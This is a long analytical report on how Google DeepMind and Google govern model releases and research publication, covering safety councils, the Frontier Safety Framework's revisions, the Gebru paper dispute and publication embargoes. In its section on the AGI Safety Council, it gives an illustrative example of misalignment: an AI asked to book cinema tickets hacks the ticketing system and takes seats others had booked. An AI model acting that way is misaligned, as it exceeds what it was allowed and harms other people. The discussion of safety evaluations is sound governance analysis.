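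Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) sets out its joint policy with Isomorphic Labs on biological risks. The post describes four steps for making models such as Gemini safe: working out how somebody might misuse the model, testing it, adding safeguards and monitoring its use. It also offers trusted researchers access to the lab's latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. It does not mention the council or any review of papers.

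Helen King, the council's other co-chair, was firmer about products that month. She told Axios that if a model reached a critical capability level and the safeguards were not ready, "we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). A critical capability level is an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards, and King said no model had reached one. Her commitment covers launches, but a paper explaining how to build such a model could cause harm even if the model were never launched.

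In 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful model for drug discovery and, going further than it did with AlphaFold 3, kept it entirely to itself, leaving scientists who build open-source tools to guess at its methods, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. The council might review joint work with Isomorphic as a collaboration, but a model that Isomorphic builds alone appears to fall outside what it reviews. Alphabet could therefore keep research secret without a decision by the council by moving the work to Isomorphic.

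## The AGI Safety Council and the bodies that approve model releases

Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, leads the lab's other safety council, the AGI Safety Council. Dragan and colleagues, who include Legg, write that the council analyses the risks of AGI and the best ways to handle them, and makes "recommendations on safety measures". They did not name its other members.

Dragan and colleagues concentrate on two sources of severe harm from AGI. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment is when the system pursues a goal that people did not intend. For example, a misaligned system asked to book cinema tickets might hack into the ticketing system and take seats that other people had already booked.

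The Responsibility and Safety Council applies the AI Principles to all of the lab's research, so it also deals with more ordinary harms, such as bias in an image generator. A project on catching models that hide their intentions would fall more naturally to Legg's AGI Safety Council, and a new Gemini model that was good at hacking could concern both. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the AGI Safety Council "works closely" with the Responsibility and Safety Council, but Google DeepMind has published nothing that ranks one above the other. Outsiders do not know who would settle the disagreement if Legg's council wanted to slow down a project that the other council was happy with.

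### The Frontier Safety Framework

The most specific public statements about the councils' powers come from the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's protocol for severe risks from its most capable models. The Framework uses critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm.

The lab runs tests called early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to each level. It sets an alert threshold a little below each level, so a model is unlikely to pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the threshold, staff analyse the risk and write a response plan. Most plans add security to stop people stealing the model's weights, and safeguards to stop users misusing the model.

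Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The lab aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached the thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the lab would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. The framework did not name anyone who would make that decision, and said only that the lab was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies".

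In version 2.0 of the Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would be "reviewed and approved" by bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The lab did not describe the Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the lab was implementing the Framework.

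The power to approve a plan is stronger than the "advising and partnering" described on the lab's web page. A response plan could also be important because it might put a model on hold. But the company could send a plan to one council and skip the other, because the wording included "such as" and "and/or". The lab also did not explain what would happen if a council refused to approve a plan.

Version 2.0 also required a check just before general release. If a model had reached a critical level for misuse, an "appropriate corporate governance body" first had to judge its safety case adequate. A safety case is an argument, set out so that others can assess it, that the developers have reduced the severe risks enough. The lab did not say which body would make this judgment.

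Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, omitted all three names. It also dropped the AGI Safety Council's periodic review, the promise that someone would approve the response plan, and the statement that a plan might put a model on hold. In place of the periodic review, the lab promised to assess at least once a year whether it was following the Framework, and to have unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the result.

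The check on the safety case remained and now covered more releases. Version 2.0 had required an "appropriate governance function" to find the case adequate before a model that had reached a critical level became generally available. The new rule required this before any external deployment of such a model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the check also applied before large-scale use inside Google.

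In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The governance function must now find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached a tracked or critical level is deployed externally. It can also allow a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of the model's capabilities.

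Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework has a new one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind says it has "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", but names no council, forum or executive. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but objected that the lab had not explained who can block a deployment, how escalation works, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

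Those gaps matter because the governance function can veto some releases. A model that has reached one of the levels may be released only after the function accepts the risk. The function may consider what other companies' models can do, and may accept more risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and should balance safety with innovation.

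It is also unclear whether anyone has used the veto. Helen King told Axios in July 2026 that no model had reached a critical level. If so, nobody had yet needed to judge a safety case before a release, although a model might have reached one of the lower tracked levels.

Google DeepMind has not explained why it removed the councils' names. It may have given the work to another body, or wanted to reorganise its committees without amending a published commitment each time. Its web page still listed both councils in March 2026, six months after version 3.0, so it had not abolished them.

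### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Google has publicly named one body that approves releases. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) states that its model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go separately through central risk reviews and other launch forums. A Gemini model and a Google product that uses it can therefore need approval from different people.

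The forum may be the Framework's "appropriate governance function", since both make decisions before a release. But the lab still used the vaguer term in version 3.1, two months after Google had publicly named the forum. The word "appropriate" also suggests that more than one body can fill the role. The company might send ordinary launches to the forum and models with dangerous capabilities to someone more senior, or it might require both to agree.

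A year earlier, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) had described "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" who assessed test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". They also oversaw the company's frameworks and policies. These reviewers may have been the forum's members, but Google did not name them or say whether any of them also sat on the Responsibility and Safety Council. If the same executives sat on both, the council's recommendations could strongly influence the forum's decisions without being binding.

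Google's descriptions of its governance in the 2025 and 2026 reports leave out both of the lab's councils. This doesn't necessarily mean that the councils had no part in releases, because version 2.0 of the Framework, published in the same month as the 2025 report, named both as bodies that could approve response plans.

Google (2025) was similarly vague that April in a filing with the OECD, which was monitoring how companies apply a G7 code of conduct on AI. Google wrote that outside groups which test its models report their results to "the internal team and governance groups", although Dragan and colleagues had named both councils 20 days earlier. Google evidently leaves the lab's councils out of some company-wide accounts even while they are active, so their absence from the 2026 account is weak evidence that they had lost influence.

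The February 2026 report describes another council with a similar name, the AGI Futures Council, which consists of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. Its topics include spreading the benefits of AGI widely, priorities for technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards.

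The AGI Futures Council probably has the most senior members of any of these bodies, but its stated power is only to make recommendations. Its members may have considerable power in their other roles, since directors can question management and senior managers can change a launch. But Google has not described the council as a body that project teams ask for approval. Because it considers international standards and scientific ambitions, it is unlikely to examine individual models, let alone papers.

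| Body | Subject | Stated power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | The lab's research, projects and collaborations | Evaluates and advises; under Framework 2.0, could review and approve response plans | Google DeepMind, web page; Google DeepMind, Framework 2.0 |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks from future AI | Recommends safety measures; under Framework 2.0, could approve response plans and reviewed implementation | Dragan and colleagues; Google DeepMind, Framework 2.0 |
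| Trust & Compliance Council | Not described | Under Framework 2.0, could review and approve response plans | Google DeepMind, Framework 2.0 |
| "Appropriate governance function" | Models that have reached a tracked or critical level | Determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable before deployment | Google DeepMind, Framework 3.1 |
| Launch Review forum | Model launches | Reviews and approves | Google, 2026 report |
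| AGI Futures Council | Long-term effects of AGI | Gives perspectives and recommendations | Google, 2026 report |

Outside testers also contribute evidence to release decisions. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies early access to Gemini 3, and firms such as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode also assessed it. These groups may find a problem that persuades Google to delay a model, but Google has not given them a vote on its release.

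### When a safety test is also a research paper

The same piece of work can require decisions about whether to release a model and whether to publish a paper. Suppose researchers at the lab write 50 hacking tasks to test whether a new Gemini model could help with a serious cyber attack. Google needs the scores to decide whether to release the model. The researchers also want to publish the tasks, their method and the scores.

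If the model fails nearly all the tasks and does no better on the lab's other tests, it has not reached any of the Framework's levels. Under the Framework, the severe risk then counts as acceptable without a safety case, and the Launch Review forum can approve the release once it is satisfied about other matters, such as child safety.

Publishing the paper could still raise three objections, none of which is a reason to hold back the model. Attackers might learn from the paper which stages of an attack AI already handles well, which could make it too hazardous to publish. If the paper showed that a competitor's model scored higher, somebody at Google might object on commercial or reputational grounds. Future models might also learn the published answers in training, which would invalidate the test.

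If the model instead completed almost every task, the governance function might refuse to let Google deploy it. The researchers could still have a good case for publishing their method, because other companies could use it to find the same danger in their own models. The researchers might leave out the most harmful tasks and publish the rest.

An argument that justifies releasing a model may not justify publishing the paper. Google might release the model because a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, so another adds little risk. If nobody else has published hacking tasks like those in the paper, Google cannot use the same argument to show that the paper is harmless.

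The Framework's definitions support treating research publication and model release as separate decisions. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". A paper that describes a test does not give anyone access to a model, so it falls outside the rule that the governance function must accept the risk before an external deployment.

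Papers can come out on a different timetable from model releases. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the Framework, it pointed readers to a recent paper describing its evaluations. The paper included ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, along with experts' forecasts of future capabilities. Because the paper was already out, whoever cleared it cannot have relied on an approval under the published Framework.

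In March 2025, Google published a method for testing whether AI systems could carry out cyber attacks, covering every phase of an attack. It later assessed Gemini 3 for cyber risks and for harmful manipulation, a category the lab added to the Framework in September 2025. The paper came out at least about six months before anyone could have approved Gemini 3 under the updated Framework.

A launch can lead Google to publish test results that it might otherwise have kept private. In its 2025 report, Google listed technical reports and model cards (short summaries of a model's uses and risks) among its governance requirements for models. With Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". But the researchers in the example want to publish much more than a summary of the scores, and Google has not said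 whether the forum that approves the model also approves the summary.

The Framework also provides for sharing results in confidence. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments. This may include the tests' design and results. The lab would take account of confidentiality and "proprietary and sensitive information", and may consider telling other organisations too. Under these provisions, it could give the hacking tasks and scores to a government and still refuse to let the researchers publish them.

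## Google's company-wide review of research papers

Google researchers need the company's approval to publish a paper, and internal reviewers check each draft for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Eight current and former employees described this standard review to Reuters, in an article that Business Recorder also published as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in Google's Montreal office, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

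In 2020 Google added a further round of review for what it called "sensitive topics". Three employees told Reuters that it began in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they started work on:

- analysis of faces or of sentiment
- the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation
- bias in Google's own services
- dozens of other subjects, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, home security, location data, telecoms, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content

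Some of these subjects justify closer review. Software that guesses people's politics from their faces could do a lot of harm, and a computer scientist may not know the relevant law. But a paper on insurance or telecoms seems unlikely to be hazardous merely because of its subject. In its instructions to staff, Google explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". That explanation included reputation among the concerns, whereas a year earlier the company had publicly described its research review in terms of potential abuse.

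Whittlestone and Ovadya had also wanted early review, but by something like an ethics board, whereas Google sent its researchers to lawyers and publicists.

### What reviewers asked authors to reword

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results, political polarisation and too little diversity of content; mentioned YouTube | Said the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; authors had removed all references to Google products |
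| AI for understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Said the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations |
| Personal data and copyrighted text that AI reproduces from its training material | Said this could infringe copyrights or violate European privacy law | Left out the legal risks |

The evidence is strongest for the paper on recommendation systems. Reuters reviewed a draft and heard internal correspondence read aloud. In it, a senior manager told the authors shortly before publication to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The published paper did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the changes to the other two papers.

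Google published the paper on training data with its main finding, that AI could repeat personal data and even a page of a Harry Potter novel. A company's lawyers would naturally object to its own scientists suggesting that such a system broke the law, and other people could work out the legal consequences from the finding. The review was slow, with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. The change to the recommendation paper did more harm, because the published version would give readers a much more favorable view of the technology.

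It is unclear how common such requests were. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. Three known cases are few by comparison, but Reuters could find only cases that someone was willing to discuss. Four staff researchers, including senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment to Reuters, though its website said its scientists had "substantial" freedom.

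Putting a subject on the list did not ban it. The recent publications Google chose to feature in its February 2025 report include a set of tools for finding health-related bias in large language models. But the report's selection of published papers cannot show what their drafts contained.

### The demand to withdraw Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she wrote a paper about the risks of large language models with five other people, most of them at Google. The authors argued that:

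- training the models cost a great deal of energy and money
- the training data were too large for anyone to check for abusive language
- the models diverted effort from research that might produce real understanding
- people could use the fluent text to deceive others

Google used one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

The paper passed internal review a day after Gebru submitted it on 7 October, according to Vice. On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, told the authors to retract it. Gebru described what followed in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). She repeatedly asked whether Google wanted her to add or remove something. On 27 November, the deadline for retracting the paper, she sent a six-page response to the feedback and asked to discuss it further. Kacholia replied the next Monday, asking her to confirm that she had either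 retracted the paper or removed the authors' names. On 2 December, Gebru announced that Google had forced her out.

Dean wrote in an email to staff that a cross-functional team had reviewed the paper as part of the regular process and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". In particular, he said, it ignored recent research on making language models more energy-efficient and less biased. In a public statement quoted by Information Age, he added that it did not help to highlight risks without pointing out ways to understand and reduce them. He also complained that the authors had allowed only a day for review before submitting the paper to a conference, when Google required two weeks.

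The authors and their colleagues disputed nearly all of this. The paper had 128 references. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and found that it mentioned several efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias, but argued that these efforts were not enough. Google employees published a letter that used data from internal reviews to contest the two-week requirement. Gebru said she had never seen such a process and did not know who the reviewers were. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, pointed out that the conference would conduct its own substantial review of the paper.

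Dean may have been right that the paper omitted some relevant research, but reviewers normally ask for missing references, and Bender said she was very open to adding more. The stated grounds would justify a request for changes much better than a demand to withdraw the paper. Google could have had an undisclosed commercial or reputational reason, since the paper criticised a technology central to its business, but no published document establishes one.

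Gebru and Google also disagree about how her job ended. According to Dean, she had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Google said that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had only asked to discuss a last date after her holiday. This dispute does not change the basic facts about the paper. Fortune (2020) also reported that Google had asked her to withdraw it, and Dean defended the judgement behind that request. This is the best documented case because the demand was openly acknowledged, whereas most other claims about Google blocking research rest on unnamed sources.

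The case also shows that Google's approval of a paper was not final, because a vice president could demand a retraction six weeks later. Gebru said she had expected something milder. In earlier cases, she said, public relations and policy staff had objected to particular wording and the results had been watered down. Reuters could not determine whether her paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

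Kacholia's alternative of removing the Google employees' names suggests that the company's power was limited. Google could stop its employees from putting their names on the paper, but it could not order Bender to abandon it because she worked for a university. If all the authors had worked at Google, removing their names would have left nobody to publish it.

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship".

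### The changes Google announced in 2021

Dean said in December 2020 that Google was working on its paper reviews, because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". In a February 2021 memo, he told staff that the company could have handled Gebru's departure with more sensitivity and would clarify its process for publishing sensitive research, according to SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.

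Executives made a firmer promise to change the review procedures, this time before July, at an internal meeting, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Reuters obtained a recording of the meeting. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and help scientists navigate the reviews. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google also brought its responsible AI teams together in a central organisation that month.

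A questionnaire could have told researchers at the start that a project counted as sensitive, so that they could talk to the lawyers before spending a year on it. But it would not have solved the problems Gebru complained about, which were that she did not know who had judged her paper and that Kacholia would not discuss the judgement with her. Clearer rules might even make it easier to restrict papers, since a manager could cite a rule instead of having to defend an unexpected order, as Kacholia did.

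### The Responsible Innovation team and the Responsible AI Council

Google also had a central team, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), that reviewed projects against the AI Principles. Jen Gennai founded and led it. Google DeepMind was almost certainly referring to RESIN when it described, in its October 2023 answer to the British government, a central team dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI before launch. RESIN consulted Google's specialists in machine learning fairness, security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences, and asked the company's employee resource groups about cultural context.

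About three months later Google broke the team up. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai left and about 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team in Google's global affairs division. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reported that the other 10% stayed in RESIN, which also lost Sara Tangdall, another influential member. Both are short summaries of a WIRED story, and both mention employees' concern about Google's commitment to responsible AI.

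The move could have strengthened or weakened the reviews. Most of the reviewers kept working for Google, and a trust and safety department deals with misuse of products every day, so it may have had more influence over product teams than a small ethics group did. But the reviewers lost the leader who had built the team, and an ethical objection may be easier to overlook in a large department with many other duties. The central responsibility work seems to have stayed in trust and safety. Laurie Richardson, the department's vice president, signed the forewords to Google's February 2025 and February 2026 progress reports on responsible AI.

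In 2023, Google's company-wide Responsible AI Council sat above the reviewers. It included senior executives and was separate from the lab's similarly named council. Google DeepMind told the British government that the Responsible AI Council assessed novel and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. The lab did not mention papers or explain what would happen if the two councils disagreed. The Trust & Compliance Council that the lab named in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 may be a successor to the Responsible AI Council, but the only evidence is that both are Google councils that deal with related subjects.

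RESIN and the Responsible AI Council dealt with projects and models, whereas Gebru's paper went through a system for reviewing manuscripts. A publication reviewer could therefore have objected to a paper even if an ethics team had approved the project in principle.

### What applies to a Google DeepMind paper

Before the 2023 merger, Google Brain's research papers went through Google's company-wide review, while DeepMind had its own review committee. Google has not published the procedure that now applies to researchers from both groups.

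Suppose researchers at the lab find that Gemini sometimes repeats private emails from its training data, and they want to publish their method for extracting the emails. If Google runs the two reviews in sequence, staff at the lab would first consider the ethical risks, perhaps with the council's help, and then Google's reviewers would check for confidential information and consult the lawyers. If the lab's review has replaced Google's, the lab would handle all of this itself. If Google has merged the reviews, the researchers would submit the paper once, and people from both organisations would comment on it together.

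Two reviews in sequence would make sense because they would check for different things. A council that judges research against the AI Principles has no obvious reason to search a paper for trade secrets, while Google has good reason to keep doing so, particularly when the paper is about Gemini. Google also arranges its launch reviews this way, with separate approvals for a model and for the products built on it. In 2023 Google DeepMind said its own process for models extended into a similar one for Google's applications. But both descriptions are about models and applications, and may not apply to papers, which do not become products.

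The council's remit is some evidence that it replaced Google's company-wide review for the lab's papers. The company says the council "evaluates Google DeepMind’s research", and before the merger DeepMind's committee explicitly reviewed papers. The lab's council, rather than a central Google team, also reviewed the impact assessments for the first Gemini models.

DeepMind was also able to publish criticism of large language models before the merger. Some months before chatbots became widely available, its researchers produced a long survey of the models' risks, including bias, leaks of private data and misinformation. The survey covered some of the same risks as the paper Google had told Gebru to withdraw. DeepMind may have had its own, more permissive review, but Google may equally have become more tolerant after the protests, or preferred how the survey described the risks.

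Nicholas Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018 and left Google DeepMind for the AI company Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that Brain was by far the best place to do research in an open environment when he joined, and that its merger into DeepMind was the most important change since then. In a short commentary on the post, also titled *Career Update*, Willison attributes Carlini's departure partly to friction over publishing his research after the merger.

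If Carlini's papers had continued through Google's old review under the old rules, the merger should have made little difference to him. His experience therefore suggests that something changed, but it fits all three arrangements. The lab could have added its own review to Google's, replaced Google's review with a stricter one, or taken part in a joint review. Google could also have tightened its own rules at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to the council. The press reports of April 2025 are also ambiguous. TNW mentions stricter vetting and additional bureaucracy, which sounds like an extra layer of review, but a single demanding process could feel much the same to an author.

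Some evidence also suggests that the procedures were merged. When Hassabis announced the merger, he said that the lab had to simplify its decision-making, and two full reviews of every paper would be hard to reconcile with that aim. In 2023 Google was also building the evaluation of new models into its existing procedures for trust and safety and for business risk. In its 2026 report, Google called its approach to responsible AI "fully embedded" in both product development and research.

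In 2023 the lab already had one combined review, which covered data. Researchers who wanted to train a model on new data had to send a request to a dedicated team, which checked where the data came from and whether the licence allowed the use. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff contributed, and the reviewers also checked that the data had been collected in line with the AI Principles. A review of papers could work in the same way, with one person objecting on hazard grounds and another on commercial grounds, but the data review shows only that the lab could organise such a process.

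More recent statements by the company leave the council's role in publication unclear. In a December 2025 post about its work with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments and implements measures to reduce the risks. Implementing measures is a more active role than advising, but a paper need not have an ethics and safety assessment.

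The lab's papers most likely go through some form of two reviews in sequence, one by the council and one by Google. A large company is unlikely to stop checking its employees' papers for secrets, and the lab still says that its council evaluates research. But the council may see only a few unusual papers, and Google may no longer use its 2020 list of sensitive topics. If there are two reviews, an author at the lab could satisfy the council and still have to reword the paper for Google's lawyers, so a change to a published paper would not by itself be evidence that the council had asked for it.

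## Who can block, delay or change a paper

There is no public record of the Responsibility and Safety Council blocking, delaying or requiring changes to a research paper. The only power Google DeepMind clearly gives the council is to advise. Others at Google have gone further. A vice president demanded the withdrawal of Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020, and newspapers reported in 2023 and 2025 that the company had made new rules for holding research back.

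### The council's record on papers

Google DeepMind says the council evaluates the lab's research and advises the teams that produce it. The closest known case of advice about a particular paper is AlphaFold 3, where the council gave feedback on a release that included an article in *Nature*. The release also included a web server, so the feedback may not have been about the article.

The evidence that the council can require changes depends on the verb "implement". In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the council works across teams to "implement relevant technical and policy mitigations". If it can do so without the developers' agreement, its role is more than advisory. A technical mitigation might be a filter that blocks dangerous questions to a model, and the equivalent for a paper might be cutting a laboratory protocol or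 leaving out the code. But Isaac and Larter were announcing a research partnership and had no particular reason to define the council's powers, and working "across teams" could easily mean that the teams had agreed to the measures.

There is no known case of the council delaying a paper. DeepMind's earlier review committee suggested that the company slow down some research, but that advice concerned future work, not finished manuscripts.

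No known account from the company or its staff describes a veto by the council either. How much this absence matters depends on how likely a veto would be to become public. Gebru announced what had happened to her, had a co-author outside Google and attracted thousands of supporters. A researcher who could not publish a training trick might start another project instead, and in Britain might also have signed the agreement never to criticise the company. The lack of accounts is therefore decent evidence that the council does not regularly block prominent papers on the harms of AI, but hardly any evidence about whether it occasionally blocks obscure papers.

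### The case for a veto

Senior executives chair the council, its remit includes research, and version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework named it among the bodies that could approve plans for handling dangerous models. These facts give some support to the idea that the council can stop a paper, but they don't establish it.

Executives can tell employees not to publish, but that authority comes from their jobs. If Lila Ibrahim or Helen King stopped a paper, she might be using a power she would have had without the council, so it wouldn't show that the council itself can block papers. It is also unclear whose papers each of them could stop. Megan Kacholia, who demanded the withdrawal of Gebru's paper, was a vice president in Google Research, where Gebru worked. King runs the responsibility team, and most people who write papers about Gemini presumably do not report to her.

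Ibrahim's authority depends on her job, so it may have changed when her title did. The lab's web page listed her as chief operating officer in March 2026, but by August Fortune (2026) gave her title as chief AI readiness officer. It is not publicly known what the new post allows her to stop, or whether she still chairs the council.

The council's remit to "evaluate" research doesn't establish that it can block, delay or change a paper, because evaluators don't always make the final decision. For example, one of *Nature*'s referees advised against publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, but the editors published it anyway. The council's evaluations may also be only advisory.

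The council's role in the Framework is better evidence that it could block a paper, since a body that can approve a plan can presumably refuse to. But the plans were about models, Google DeepMind could have sent them to a different body, and it removed the council's name from the Framework in September 2025. The Framework also supports the opposite conclusion, that the council can't block papers, because Google DeepMind put the council's power to approve plans in writing and has published no similar statement about papers.

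Together, the three facts make a practical veto plausible. If a group of senior executives advised against publication, most researchers would give up, even if the rules allowed them to publish. A paper might still be published if another executive supported it, because that executive could ignore advice that a junior author could not. If so, the council's power over a paper depends largely on who else wants it published. That power would be greatest over papers that no executive cares about, which could include research that makes the company's products look bad.

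### The case for an advisory body

The main reason to think the council only advises is the way Google DeepMind describes it. The company has told governments, scientists and the general public that the council evaluates, reviews, recommends, gives feedback and informs. Stronger language has appeared a few times, but not about manuscripts. The Framework mentioned approval, the report on the image generator Imagen 3 referred to release decisions, and Isaac and Larter wrote about implementing measures.

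In its February 2026 report, Google distinguishes between approving and recommending. It uses "approves" for the lab's Launch Review forum and gives the AGI Futures Council only a power to recommend. The passage does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, so it does not settle which description fits that council.

The company has never published a refusal by the council, but this is a much weaker argument that the council cannot refuse. No refusal by the Launch Review forum is public either, even though Google openly states that the forum approves releases.

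A separate forum decides on model releases, but this is little help in working out who can block a paper. A company could put one body in charge of models and another in charge of papers, and still let both block a paper. Google lists research as one of seven layers in its governance of AI, by which it means studies that identify risks in its models and products. In describing these layers, Google mentions reviews before the launch of a model or application but no equivalent for a paper.

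It is still more likely that the council only advises, mostly because of the consistent wording. If so, someone else must have delayed and blocked the papers described in newspaper reports.

### The 2023 rule on papers and products

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Google would let its researchers release AI papers only after it had used their findings in its products. The newspaper's sources knew about the meeting where Google announced the change, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Engström (2023), also relying on the Post, wrote that Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, introduced the policy.

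Google reportedly adopted the rule for commercial reasons, because ChatGPT had surprised the company and it worried that Google Research papers had helped OpenAI develop the chatbot. Google also began turning papers into products faster and evaluating them in new ways, so the rule did not necessarily mean a long wait for every author.

Even so, a rule like this ties a paper to a product schedule. A six-month embargo ends on a known date, but a paper held for a product has to wait until the product is ready, and if Google cancels the product, the authors may never get an answer. The two summaries also differ on how strict the rule was. Engström wrote that the public should see a product before the scientific article. According to Fox Business, Google needed only a chance to use the findings. Under that version, a paper with no commercial use, such as a proof of why a training method works,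 might be published at once.

OpenAI was also publishing less, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a different reason. He told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because open-sourcing AI made no sense if AGI was going to be as powerful as he expected. His concern was danger, while Google's was reportedly competition, though people waiting to read the papers could not have told which reason applied. Fox Business suggested that fear of lawsuits over copyrighted training material could also discourage companies from sharing research.

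Fox Business asked Google for comment and printed no reply. Its report did not mention the council, and there is little reason to think the council was involved. Google may have announced the rule at a time when DeepMind still had its own review committee, before the merger in April 2023. The report is therefore good evidence that a research manager at Google could delay papers, but much weaker evidence of what DeepMind's scientists had to do.

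While DeepMind was considering a trial of its own chatbot for 2023, Hassabis said that AI researchers had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including some countries, who read their work without contributing any of their own. He suggested that the field might soon have to stop publishing openly. His concern about countries could have been about safety, competition or both.

### The 2025 embargo and the reports of blocked papers

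The Financial Times report of April 2025 was about Google DeepMind itself. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the six-month embargo applied to some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, meaning ones that could benefit competitors. Researchers had particular trouble publishing work that might reveal a commercially valuable technique or expose a weakness in a product. The embargo presumably would not have affected a paper on nuclear fusion.

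Several current and former employees told the newspaper that they could publish some papers only late or not at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. ITdaily also describes a ban on papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, which is ordinary, since most companies would stop an employee from publishing a trade secret. Withholding the results that Sherwood News mentions, in which Google's own models did badly, is harder to defend because customers and other researchers would want to know about them.

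The reported requirement for several approvals could also block more papers even if no individual approver became stricter. In a hypothetical case where each paper needs approval from four managers, and each independently approves 90% of papers, about 66% would get through (0.9⁴). Real managers would often object to the same papers, and authors can revise and try again, so the effect would probably be smaller. It is not publicly known how many approvers a paper needs or who they are, though the council could be one of them.

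In reply, the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. As Nolan reports it, the company neither confirmed nor denied the embargo or the blocking of any paper.

Neither Nolan nor TNW mentions the council when describing the newspaper's report. The full article may contain details they left out, but if seven scientists had blamed a panel of executives for delaying their work, at least one of the two would probably have mentioned it. The newspaper's sources also said the aim was to protect the lab's edge over competitors, which fits management policy better than it fits a review against the AI Principles.

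### Staff accounts since the embargo

Staff accounts from 2025 and 2026 support the general picture but add little about who makes the decisions. Nicholas Carlini left the lab in March 2025, partly because of friction over publishing. In August 2026, Nolan interviewed three current and two former employees about why so many of their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Nolan does not list publication rules among the reasons they gave.

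That explanation came instead from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. Its founder, Tom Hurd, said the lab's position had worsened at about the same time as the rules became tighter. By Zeki's figures, about 12 researchers and engineers joined the lab for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two did in the third quarter of 2026. But much else happened in those three years, including the merger and the race to improve Gemini. Of the people who left in the most recent year, 14% went to OpenAI, which had also become more reluctant to publish, so they at least are unlikely to have left mainly to publish more.

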